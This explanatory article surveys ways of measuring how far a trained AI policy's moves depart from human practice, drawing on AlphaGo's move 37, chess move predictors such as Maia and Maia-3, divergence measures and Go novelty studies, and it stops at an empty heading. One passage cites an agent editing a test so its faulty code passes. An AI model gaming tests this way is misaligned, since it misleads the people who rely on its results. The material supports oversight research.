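# Measuring how far a trained policy's strategies depart from human practice

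## What a measure of departure from human practice consists of

A computer program that learns from the results of its own actions can win a game or complete a task in ways that people do not use. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure that difference. Designers of video-game characters want it to be small, since players like opponents who seem human. Chess officials want to spot players who secretly take their moves from a computer. AI safety researchers could use the measure to detect when a system has stopped working in ways its supervisors would recognise. All of them need a record or model of what people do, a decision about what counts as one piece of behaviour, and a rule that turns the comparison into a score.

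The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game it placed a black stone on the fifth line, in the middle of empty space. According to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), the announcers and many of the Go players in the room thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, a retrospective by DeepMind's head, recalls the same reaction and adds that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

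After the match, Google published DeepMind's estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. This estimate and the commentators' reaction illustrate two long-established ways of measuring departure from human practice. One is to compute how probable an action is under a model of human play, and the other is to ask people who know the game whether a person would do it. *CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette, 2025), a paper on building human-like game players, sorts existing methods in much the same way, into statistical tests of deviation from observed human behaviour and judgments by observers who do not know whether a person or a machine produced what they see.

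Expert judgment and AlphaGo's probability estimate agreed on move 37, but they were less independent than they look. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015, says in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit that no experienced human player would ever have played the move. He supports this by citing AlphaGo's own estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it.

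Game 4 makes the figure harder to interpret. Lee Sedol won that game with his move 78, and Google gave it the same 1 in 10,000 chance. Michael Redmond, a professional who was commentating in English, called it "really brilliant", as the American Go E-Journal (2016) reported. A person and a machine therefore each played a move with this probability in the same match, so one improbable move cannot show that its player was not human. Rare moves are common as a class because each position offers so many of them. A Go position has about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person would play one of those 200 on 2% of turns, or nearly twice in a game of ordinary length.

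### Policy, strategy, trajectory, human reference

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, defines a policy as a probability distribution over the legal moves in a position, written p(a|s) for action a in situation s. More generally, a policy for any task is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each available action a probability in each situation. We can't observe a human policy directly, but we can estimate one from enough records of what people did.

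A trajectory is the full recorded sequence of actions that an agent or a person takes on one task, such as the score sheet of a Go game or the command log of a programming session. A strategy is a recognisable way of reaching a goal through several actions, and many different action sequences can carry it out. For example, building a position that faces the centre of the Go board is a strategy, and different games can carry it out with different moves or with the same moves in a different order.

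A departure score is any number that measures how far an agent's behaviour is from the human reference, which is the record or model of human behaviour used for comparison.

AlphaGo shows how to build a human reference from records. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, an online Go site, and trained a 13-layer network to raise the probability it gave to the move the human had chosen. A network of this kind estimates how likely a person is to play a given move. On positions not used in training, the best version's top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time. Their paper describes the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and the version that played Lee Sedol may have differed in its details.

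### Which humans, and what unit of behaviour

The "human" in DeepMind's 1 in 10,000 estimate for move 37 is a player like those in the KGS data, who held ranks from 6 to 9 dan on that server. In 35.4% of the games, the weaker side started with extra stones as a handicap. These players were strong, but generally weaker than Lee Sedol, and a network trained only on the games of world-class professionals might have given move 37 a quite different probability. The network extrapolated its estimate from other positions, and nobody can check it by counting, because a position from the middle of a serious game practically never comes up again.

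A departure score also depends on when the human reference data was produced. Fan Hui credits AlphaGo's style with freeing human players from tradition. If he is right, a network trained on human games played after 2016 would presumably assign a higher probability to moves like AlphaGo's move 37. A departure score is hard to interpret unless its author says who the humans were, how skilled they were and when they acted.

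People also differ from one another, so a reader cannot tell whether a departure score is large without a human-to-human baseline, which is the score people get when compared with other people on the same tasks. For example, Rautureau and Piette criticize a well-known chess study of human-like play for giving no ceiling for its scores, although players of similar skill often choose different moves in the same position. They suggest estimating the ceiling from how internally consistent the human data are.

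The measure also needs a unit. For a language model, the smallest is the token, a word or piece of a word that the model outputs at once. In a board game, the unit is usually the move. For an agent that works on a computer, it may be the step (one command, one click), and the largest unit is the whole plan. The choice can change the result completely, because probabilities multiply along a trajectory. Suppose half of all people would choose a certain plan, and they carry it out in 1,000 equally common ways. Each way has a probability of 1 in 2,000. If one person in 1,000 would choose a second plan, and people carry it out in two equally common ways, each of those ways also has a probability of 1 in 2,000. Scoring action by action therefore gives the ordinary plan and the very odd one the same result.

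Comparing behavior in small units can also miss a departure that is obvious from the whole plan. Programmers open test files, edit them and rerun the tests every day. An agent that edits a test so that its faulty code will pass does nothing unusual at any single step, unless the reference takes into account what the earlier steps were for.

In the dissertation *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) separates differences in process from differences in outcome when measuring the styles of game players, and argues for combining the two. Lin's proposed style measure uses discretised states, which group game situations into a limited number of bins. This is one way to compare play when exact situations seldom recur.

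### Surprise, entropy and two divergences

An example with three moves shows how the distance works. Suppose in some position the human reference, Q, gives move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.3 and move C 0.1.

The surprise of an action is the negative logarithm of its probability under the human reference. In base 2, surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Move A has a surprise of 0.74 bits, move B 1.74 and move C 3.32. Move 37, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, has a surprise of about 13.3 bits.

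Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution's own actions. For people in this position it is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30 bits.

This is the average score people themselves get when the reference describes them perfectly. An agent that always plays A scores 0.74 bits, well below the human average, because its moves are easier to predict than people's. It also matches a randomly chosen person's move 60% of the time, whereas two randomly chosen people match each other only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Its low surprise does not mean that it plays like people, since no group with this spread of habits plays A every time.

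KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) corrects for the agent's own spread. It is the average extra surprise of one distribution's actions when judged by another distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × log₂( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where P is the agent's policy and the sum runs over the available actions. Splitting the logarithm gives an equivalent form, the agent's average surprise under Q minus the agent's own entropy. A deterministic agent, one that always plays the same move in a given position, has an entropy of zero. Nothing remains to subtract, and its KL divergence equals its surprise: 0.74 bits for the agent that always plays A, 3.32 for the one that always plays C. AlphaGo came close to this case, since it played whichever move its search had visited most often.

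KL divergence is not symmetric. For an agent that picks among the three moves at random, KL(P‖Q) is 0.35 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.29. For the agent that always plays A, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because people sometimes play B and C and the agent never does. KL(P‖Q), the usual direction, can also be infinite. If Q comes from raw counts of what people did, any action missing from the records has zero probability and infinite surprise, however sensible it is. A model that gives every action at least a small probability is therefore preferable.

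Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence. It is the mean of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of the distributions P and Q. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no action in common).

| Agent's policy | Average surprise (bits) | KL(P‖Q) (bits) | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays as people do | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
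| Always plays A | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Always plays C | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.76 |
| Picks at random | 1.93 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The agent that always plays A is the most human of the four by average surprise, but by either divergence it is further from people than an agent that picks its moves at random. Both rankings are correct. Average surprise is lowest for an agent that always does the most common thing, while the divergences are higher for an agent that lacks the human spread. Reporting only one of these numbers therefore means choosing, deliberately or not, which kind of departure matters.

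Surprise needs only the action that the agent took, while the divergences need the agent's whole distribution over actions, or enough repeated attempts at the same situation to estimate it. All of these measures describe a single position. A score for a whole game or task averages over many positions, so the evaluator has to choose between those that people reach and those that the agent reaches. The human reference may be based on little data for the positions that the agent reaches.

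### Departure, strength, novelty and danger

A large departure score does not mean that an agent is good. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in predicting human moves made AlphaGo much stronger, yet Google DeepMind (2017) reported that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still without learning from any human games. The score also does not measure novelty to a particular observer, which depends on what that observer has seen. An amateur may be surprised by a move that professionals have known for decades. Nor does the score measure danger, since an agent can do great harm by methods that human criminals have long used, and an unusual strategy can be harmless, as AlphaGo's move 37 was.

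A score also describes only one trained policy, and may be weak evidence about the method that produced it. In a personal blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of Move 37 by playing against itself, and that a second training run on the same human games could have missed it because the moves the program tries depend on chance.

The same question now arises for language models because of how developers train them. Training begins with imitation, in which the network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Some researchers use the resulting base model itself as a human reference. Reinforcement learning follows, and in much of it the reward depends on the outcome, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests, and not on whether a person would have worked that way. AlphaGo was trained in the same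 sequence. Its reinforcement-learning network started as an exact copy of the network that predicted human moves, was trained only on wins and losses, and then beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models, use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero.

In AlphaGo's search, the network trained to imitate humans did better than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move. In the table, training on outcomes pushes a policy away from the first row and towards the deterministic agents. Whether it ends up always playing A or always playing C depends on which move wins.

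In Go, the researchers had a complete list of legal moves and 160,000 recorded games. An agent that writes software or plans research has no such list, and there are few records of many people doing the same task. Departure is easiest to measure in chess, where researchers have built models that predict the moves of human players at different skill levels.

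## Predicting the human move in chess

DeepMind's estimate for move 37 came from a network that represented one class of player, strong amateurs on one Go server. In chess, researchers can choose the class, because Lichess, a free online chess site, publishes its users' games with the players' ratings. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) counts about 5.2 billion games in the archives for 2013 to 2023. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, with one player in ten above 2000. The strongest human players reach about 3000.

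### Training and scoring a predictor

A human move-prediction model is a network that learns to predict the move a person of a given rating will play, whether or not that move is good. One example is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*. It takes as input the current position, the seven before it, and the ratings of the player to move and the opponent. For each of the 64 squares in a position, twelve numbers mark which of the twelve kinds of piece (six per side), if any, stands there, and two more sets of numbers represent the ratings. The network outputs a score for every pair of squares that a piece could move from and to, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities over the legal moves.

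As with AlphaGo's imitation network, training raises the probability of the move the person played, or equivalently lowers its surprise. The average surprise of human moves is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each move, so a well-trained predictor can stand in for Q, the human reference in the previous section's formulas.

Researchers score a predictor on games it did not train on. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person played. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the move played. Some papers report it as perplexity, the number of equally likely moves that would give the same log-loss. Expected accuracy, which Siu and Istead report, is the average probability the model gave to the move played.

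These scores can disagree. An example is three predictions for the earlier position, in which people play move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

| Predicted probabilities of A, B, C | Accuracy | Expected accuracy | Log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (correct) | 60% | 46% | 1.30 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 (overconfident) | 60% | 56% | 1.75 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 (too even) | 60% | 37% | 1.45 |

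All three predictions have the same accuracy because they all rank A first. Expected accuracy is highest for the overconfident prediction. Only log-loss gives the correct prediction the best score, so it is the metric to use when choosing a predictor for measuring departure, even though accuracy gets more attention.

### From Maia to Maia-3

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tested whether existing chess programs, known as engines, played like people when weakened. Chess sites have long offered weak engines as opponents, usually weakening them by limiting how many moves ahead they search. The researchers limited Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, to search depths from 1 to 15 and used each version to predict human moves.

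The versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors for almost all levels of player. Even a beginner's moves are best predicted by Stockfish at full strength. If weakening an engine made it more human, the weak versions should have predicted weak players best. A weakened engine may lose as often as a person of a given rating, but it makes its mistakes in different positions.

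They also tested eight versions of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, taken from different stages of its training, and found a different pattern. The strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version matched players at one skill level much better than players at the others. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia with the same type of network as Leela but trained it on human games instead of games against itself. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. The networks reached peak accuracies of roughly 51% to 53%, and each was most accurate for players rated near its training band. Maia predicts moves without looking ahead, and adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

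*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Averaged over three skill groups, it matched 53.3% of human moves, against 51.4% for the best single Maia network, and its perplexity was 4.07 against 4.67 (roughly 2.0 bits against 2.2). Consistency improved more. The nine networks were trained separately, so neighbouring ones could give quite different predictions for the same position. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, against only 1% for Maia. This helps anyone who uses the predictor as a human reference, because the departure score depends less on exactly which rating they enter.

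Allie (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, represents a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to Carlson (2026) in *Matilda*, Allie also predicts how long the person will think, and searches longer in positions where a person would think longer.

Monroe and colleagues compared these systems on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has about 3 to 8 minutes for the whole game.

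| Model | Parameters | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in all | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, predicted human moves more accurately than Maia-2, which researchers built for this task. Unlike Maia-2, GPT-3.5 received the earlier moves of the game as input, which may account for most of the gap. When Monroe and colleagues removed the earlier positions from the input of a small version of Maia-3, its accuracy dropped from 55.4% to 54.0%.

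Differences of a percentage point between papers mean little. Siu and Istead tested Allie on nominally the same benchmark as Monroe and colleagues and got 56.4%, while Monroe and colleagues report 55.7%. One possible reason is that Siu and Istead describe removing the first 10 plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player), while Monroe and colleagues describe removing the first 10 moves, which may mean 20 plies.

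Siu and Istead's system, UniMaia, steers a chess network with instructions in plain English, such as a description of the players and the opening. On a set of slower games, the version with extra training on clock times matched fewer moves than Allie (54.9% against 56.0%) but had higher expected accuracy (44.3% against 43.5%). Neither measure is enough to determine which system's probabilities are closer to how often people play each move.

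### What the test positions leave out

Zhang and colleagues sampled the 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. They removed the first 10 moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and every position after a player first had less than 30 seconds left, because people play more erratically in a hurry. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing predictors, but the 57.1% applies only to the kinds of positions that remain.

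A human reference also has to cover the moves that the benchmark leaves out. An AI may depart most clearly from human play in its openings, and the benchmark doesn't test how well the predictor handles those. Carlson's finding that Maia-3 is relatively strongest in openings is reassuring. Time pressure is a bigger problem, because Monroe and colleagues left hurried moves out of the training data as well as the benchmark. If an evaluator scores an AI's moves in the last seconds of a game, the predictor is extrapolating from people who had time to think.

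The set also has only 205 positions from players rated above 2850, which leaves a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points for that group. Monroe and colleagues therefore added blitz games from August and September 2025 at both ends of the rating scale, bringing the total to 1,087,778 positions, and used this larger set to compare models by skill level. On it, Maia-3's lead over earlier models grew with rating.

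### Elite players and engine accounts

The natural human reference for a very strong AI is the strongest players, but Maia-3 is least reliable at predicting their moves. In a single-author preprint, Carlson tested its 23-million-parameter version on players rated above 2500. It matched 62.9% of moves at 2700–2800 but 59.8% at 2900–3000. The training data is the likely cause. Monroe and colleagues gave equal weight to each 100-point band up to 2600 but put everyone above that into a single band, so the network had little data from which to learn how a 3200 player differs from a 2700 player. Carlson also raised the rating input from 2400 to 3200 in three fixed positions. In one of them, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that the sparse training data could hardly justify.

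Carlson's system, Matilda, leaves Maia-3 unchanged and corrects its output. It takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, has Stockfish evaluate each, and passes the probabilities and evaluations to a small network that raises or lowers the probability of each move. That network is also trained on human games, so it learns when strong players' moves agree with Stockfish's evaluations and when they don't. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, log-loss fell by 18.5% and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, log-loss fell by less than 1%.

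To find out whether the engine was responsible, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with the Stockfish evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by about 0.5%. Adding the evaluations gave a further 9.6% improvement at ratings above 3000, and using Leela instead of Stockfish gave 6.6%. The evaluations helped most, by 41%, where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a clear mistake and the player had played Stockfish's top move.

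Carlson reads this as evidence of calculation: elite players check the obvious move, see that it fails and find the better one, which a network trained on patterns can't do. But a player who secretly consults an engine would also avoid the obvious mistake and play the engine's move. Matilda is 3.8% worse than Maia-3 in the positions where players above 2800 did not play Stockfish's first choice. Carlson's best evidence against the cheating explanation comes from Go, where he repeated the test with KataGo's human-imitation network as the predictor. Engine evaluations improved predictions by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15, who had no superhuman program to consult, and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025, a difference within the margin of error. For amateurs they made almost no difference. This makes calculation plausible for chess too, though it can't rule out that some of the Lichess accounts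 used an engine.

The suspicion is well founded, because most of the raw data at the highest ratings turned out not to be human. Lichess labels automated accounts as bots and flags accounts caught breaking its rules, and Carlson looked up the status of every account in his data. Bots and flagged accounts supplied 12–42% of the unfiltered positions at 2800–2900, 59–77% at 2900–3000, and 76–98% above 3000. He excluded 2,892 accounts. Between 1000 and 2500 the data were essentially clean, so the audit doesn't undermine McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who wrote in 2020 that virtually all Lichess games were genuine and trained Maia on players rated 1100 to 1900. Monroe and colleagues describe no such filter for Maia-3, so part of what it learned about players above 2600 may be engine play.

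These percentages are high partly because of how Carlson sampled. Above 3000 he let one account contribute up to 6,000 positions a month, which gives more weight to accounts that play constantly, as bots do. A tighter cap would presumably reduce the share of bots in the dataset.

This kind of contamination makes a departure score too low for engine-like moves, which are the departures that matter most here. Suppose that in some position 60% of people play the same move, 1% find the move an engine would play, and the engine always plays its own move. A predictor fitted to a mixture of people and engines learns the blended frequencies, so it overestimates how often people play the engine's move.

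| Share of engine data | Surprise of the engine's move (bits) | Surprise of the human favourite (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.64 | 0.74 |
| 12% | 2.96 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.06 |

With 12% contamination, the measured surprise of the engine's move is already less than half its true value. At 80%, the engine's move appears ordinary and the usual human move appears odd. The predictor's accuracy won't reveal the problem if the test games come from the same unfiltered archive, because the contaminated predictor will also score well on them.

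### Why accuracy stops well short of 100%

In the three-move position, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time. Over a whole test set, the highest possible accuracy is the average probability of the most common human move, given the predictor's inputs. Tang and colleagues note that this limit must be far below 100%, since even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

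The ceiling on prediction accuracy depends on the players' skill. Monroe and colleagues separate error from randomness in players' choices, which no model can remove, from error that a better model could remove. They argue that weaker players are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy on them levels off at around 50% however large the network is. Stronger players are more consistent but harder to model, and enlarging the network helped several times as much for them. They leave open whether the ceiling keeps rising above a rating of 2600.

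Accuracy also depends on the inputs. Including earlier positions raises it mainly for weaker players, perhaps because those positions reveal something about who is playing. Training on an individual's games helps more. Carlson cites earlier work that gained 4 to 5 percentage points by retraining Maia on single players, though it needed at least 5,000 games from each.

None of these papers measures the ceiling directly, an omission that Rautureau and Piette objected to in earlier work. One could estimate it from positions that many people have faced. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected positions that hundreds of players had reached, to predict how many would make a serious mistake. Most such positions probably come early in the game, but the benchmarks remove the opening. So Maia-3's 57.1% could be close to the best possible result or several points below it. Maia-3's small gain over Allie,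 despite a much more efficient design, suggests that it is fairly close to the ceiling for weak and average players.

### Accuracy and style

A model can match many of a person's moves and still not play like that person. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading twentieth-century players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and tested two versions. One played the move the adapted network rated most probable. The other ran a search of 100 simulations guided by the same network and played the most visited move.

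They scored each version by accuracy and style. To measure style, they recorded the board before and after each move, compressed each pair of boards to a point on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into a 15 by 15 grid. They then counted how often the player's and the model's moves fell in each cell and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of counts. As a baseline, they compared two separate samples of the same player's games, which gave an average divergence of 0.046.

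| Version | Move-matching accuracy | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, unadapted | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2, adapted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Search cut accuracy by nearly half but brought the overall pattern of play closer to the player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of style, but they warn that search and compression may have smoothed the counts, which would lower the divergence without making the play more similar. This caution is warranted because a version that always plays its most probable move has no variety within a position, so adding almost any variety could reduce the divergence. The best result, 0.101, is also still far from the baseline and equals the divergence between the two most similar players in the study.

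Carlson's results support the weaker claim, that accuracy misses much of what distinguishes one player from another. Giving Matilda information about each player's identity improved log-loss in every rating band above 2500 but barely changed accuracy over the whole group. Players differ mostly in how often they choose each of several reasonable moves, and accuracy depends only on the move the model ranks first.

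### Scoring an AI's moves by excess surprise

These researchers all use the predictor to imitate people. It can also measure how far an AI departs from human play. The score for this follows from the papers' definitions, but none of the researchers computes it.

1. Choose the rating of the people to compare with, and enter it for both players.
2. For each position the AI faced, run the predictor to get a probability for every legal move.
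3. Take the surprise of the move the AI played.
4. Compute the surprise to expect from a person in that position, which is the entropy of the predictor's probabilities.
5. Subtract the expected surprise from the actual surprise, and average the result over the game.

The result is the excess surprise. A short invented game of four positions shows why the subtraction matters.

| Position | Surprise of the AI's move (bits) | Expected human surprise (bits) | Excess (bits) |
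|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious recapture; people play it 95% of the time, and so does the AI | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| The A, B, C position; the AI plays A | 0.74 | 1.30 | −0.56 |
| Eight equally popular quiet moves; the AI plays one | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| The AI plays a move with probability 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | 1.50 | +8.47 |

The quiet move has a higher surprise than the recapture, but it is not odd, because any person's move there would have been just as hard to predict. The average excess is about 1.9 bits per move, and one move accounts for all of it, so an evaluator should look at the individual moves as well as the average.

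If the predictor's probabilities are right, people score zero on average. In the A, B, C position, a single human move typically scores about 0.8 bits away from zero, so if every position were like that one, the average over a 40-move game would usually be within about 0.25 bits of zero. The probabilities have to be checked by scoring real people at the same rating. With the overconfident prediction from earlier (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), people would wrongly appear to depart from human practice by about 1.2 bits per move.

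A negative score means that the AI's moves are more predictable than a person's, which is also a departure from human play. An AI that always plays the predictor's top choice can never score above zero, because no move is less surprising than the most probable one. An AI can also score zero without playing like a person. In the A, B, C position, an AI scores zero if it plays A 78% of the time and C 22% of the time but never plays B, because its predictable moves offset its surprising ones. KL divergence would detect this, but unlike excess surprise, it needs more than a single game.

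A brilliant move and a blunder get the same departure score if people play them equally often in the same position. Suppose that 1 player in 1,000 finds a winning sacrifice in some position, and 1 in 1,000 gives away the queen for nothing. Both moves have a surprise of 9.97 bits and the same excess. The predictor learned only from the moves people played, so a move's quality affects the score only through how often people choose it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, so a weak and erratic AI may well get a higher departure score than a strong one with a strange strategy.

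Separating the two also requires a measure of move quality, which a chess engine can supply. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg convert Stockfish's evaluation of a position into a probability of winning, and count a move as a blunder if it lowers that probability by at least 10 percentage points. A move with high excess surprise that doesn't lower the probability of winning is the kind Lee Sedol faced at move 37.

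The score depends on the human rating used for comparison. Many of a grandmaster's moves are surprising by the standard of players rated 1500, so a score computed at that rating mixes skill with strangeness. No human rating matches the strength of a superhuman AI, and although Maia-3 accepts ratings up to 5000, its predictions above 2600 rest on little data. An evaluator can compute the score at a range of ratings and report the lowest. If even the lowest score is well above zero, no level of human play in the reference accounts for the moves.

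A cruder check is to count how often a move falls outside the model's most probable moves. This doesn't depend on the exact size of very small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. Carlson found that the human move was among Maia-3's 16 most probable in 99.9% of positions at ratings of 2500–2800, and in 99.7% above 3000. An AI that went outside those 16 on 3% of its moves would do so at least ten times as often as the strongest people.

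## Novelty against the record of past human games

The archive of past human games is a simpler reference for human play than a move-prediction network, which estimates how often people would choose a move. An evaluator replays a game and searches the archive for earlier games that began with the same moves. The game's novel move is the first one that produces a sequence of moves found in no earlier game. The method needs no trained model, and anyone with the same archive can check the result.

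Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used this method to study how professional Go players' decisions changed after programs surpassed them. They analysed more than 5.8 million move decisions from 1950 to 2021, taken from GoGoD, a collection of high-level games that Go historians maintain. They compared human moves with earlier human moves, but the same calculation works for an AI's games.

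### The Novelty Index

The Novelty Index of a game is 60 minus the number of its novel move. If move 10 is the first that no earlier game matches, the index is 50. The subtraction only reverses the scale, so an earlier novel move gives a higher index.

Suppose an archive holds two games, A B C D E F and A B C D G H, where each letter is a point on the board and Black and White take turns. An evaluator then scores four new games one at a time, adding each to the archive after scoring it.

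| New game | Moves | Novel move | Novelty Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3 | A B C D G K | move 6 (K) | 54 |
| Game 4 | A B K M E F | move 3 (K) | 57 |
| Game 5 | A B K L E G | move 4 (L) | 56 |
| Game 6 | A D C B E F | move 2 (D) | 58 |

Game 5 copies the new idea from game 4 but scores higher than game 3. Only one earlier game contains that idea, so game 5 has no match in the archive from the next move on. The average index can therefore rise because many players adopt the same new idea, even if few invent anything.

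Game 6 has the highest score, but it reaches the same final position as game 1, with White playing B and D in the opposite order. An evaluator who matched positions instead of sequences would not count it as new. Rotations and reflections cause a similar problem, because a Go board looks the same in eight orientations. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, deals with this by turning every game so that the first stone lies in the top-right quarter of the board. Because the definition of novelty matters so much, it is useful that Shin and colleagues include an alternative measure in their supplementary material.

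The size of the archive also affects the index. As more games accumulate, a new game will match earlier ones for more moves, so the average index should gradually fall if players' habits stay the same. A rise is therefore harder to dismiss.

"Novel" also means only that the move is missing from this archive. GoGoD collects mainly professional and other high-level games, so an opening that amateurs have played online for years would count as novel the first time a professional played it. If the archive began in 1950, a revived nineteenth-century opening would count as novel too.

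### What changed after AlphaGo

The Novelty Index does not separate good new moves from bad ones, so Shin and colleagues added a Decision Quality Index. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move the program would have chosen. The index is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the decision scores 97. The comparison took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per decision.

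Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived, and the Novelty Index rose from 2016–17. Novel moves also became associated with higher decision quality in that period.

This before-and-after design cannot establish that AI caused either change, because it has no comparison group of professionals without the programs. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two other Go studies that give better evidence on cause. One found that decision quality was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in 2017, and then improved by two percentage points in under two years, with larger gains for younger players. The other used a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

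The army result makes it likely that AI improved professionals' decisions, but it does not establish that the improvement came through novelty, as the title of Shin and colleagues' paper claims. A player who memorised a program's new opening would raise both indices without exploring anything. Shin and colleagues therefore tested whether memorisation could explain the improvement. According to Beheim's summary, they argue that the programs also improved players' reasoning and encouraged them to innovate. The data fit that account, but they also fit the possibility that the programs improved players' judgment and, separately, changed their openings.

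Beheim's own results suggest a smaller effect on openings. He analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, also taken from GoGoD. He compared the distribution of opening moves across eras and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption.

The two findings are compatible, because Beheim looked at the first two moves of each game and Shin and colleagues followed each game until it left the record. Players could return to the usual first two moves and still play a new move at move 8. The studies also measure different things. Beheim's diversity measure depends on how evenly players spread over the available openings, so it can fall even as games leave the record earlier, for instance when everyone adopts the same new opening.

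### Human practice moves

Human openings changed long before there were strong programs to copy. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in one opening sequence. According to Beheim, the move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. The Shushaku opening, popular in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, is no longer played. A program that played either today would depart from current practice, though people once played both.

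Since 2017, human Go play has changed partly by becoming more like the machine's. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes earlier work that replayed 300 years of human games and compared each move with the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement increased over the centuries, and rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Part of the long rise may be because players got better, since good players and a strong program should often find the same moves. The steep rise is harder to explain that way, and Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people copy the AI's solutions and pass them on.

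Play can also change without a visible gain in strength. Bilalić and colleagues examined more than 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that recent neural-network engines had not significantly improved the best players' decisions. Yet Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had "become a very different player in terms of style". An evaluator who tracks only the quality of human play could miss such changes in the play used as a reference.

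The same AI move can depart from human play in 2015 and be ordinary in 2025. If an evaluator scored one unchanged program against each year's latest games, its departure score would fall. A new program may also look close to human practice because people have spent years learning from its predecessors, even if it was trained without human games. People's growing use of AI tools at work will presumably have the same effect on records of office work and programming.

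The cutoff date for the reference games depends on the question. To find out whether training led a program away from what people knew, the reference should include only games played before people could study that program. Whether a supervisor would recognise a move today depends on recent practice, so the reference should include the newest games available.

### Fixing the date with KataGo

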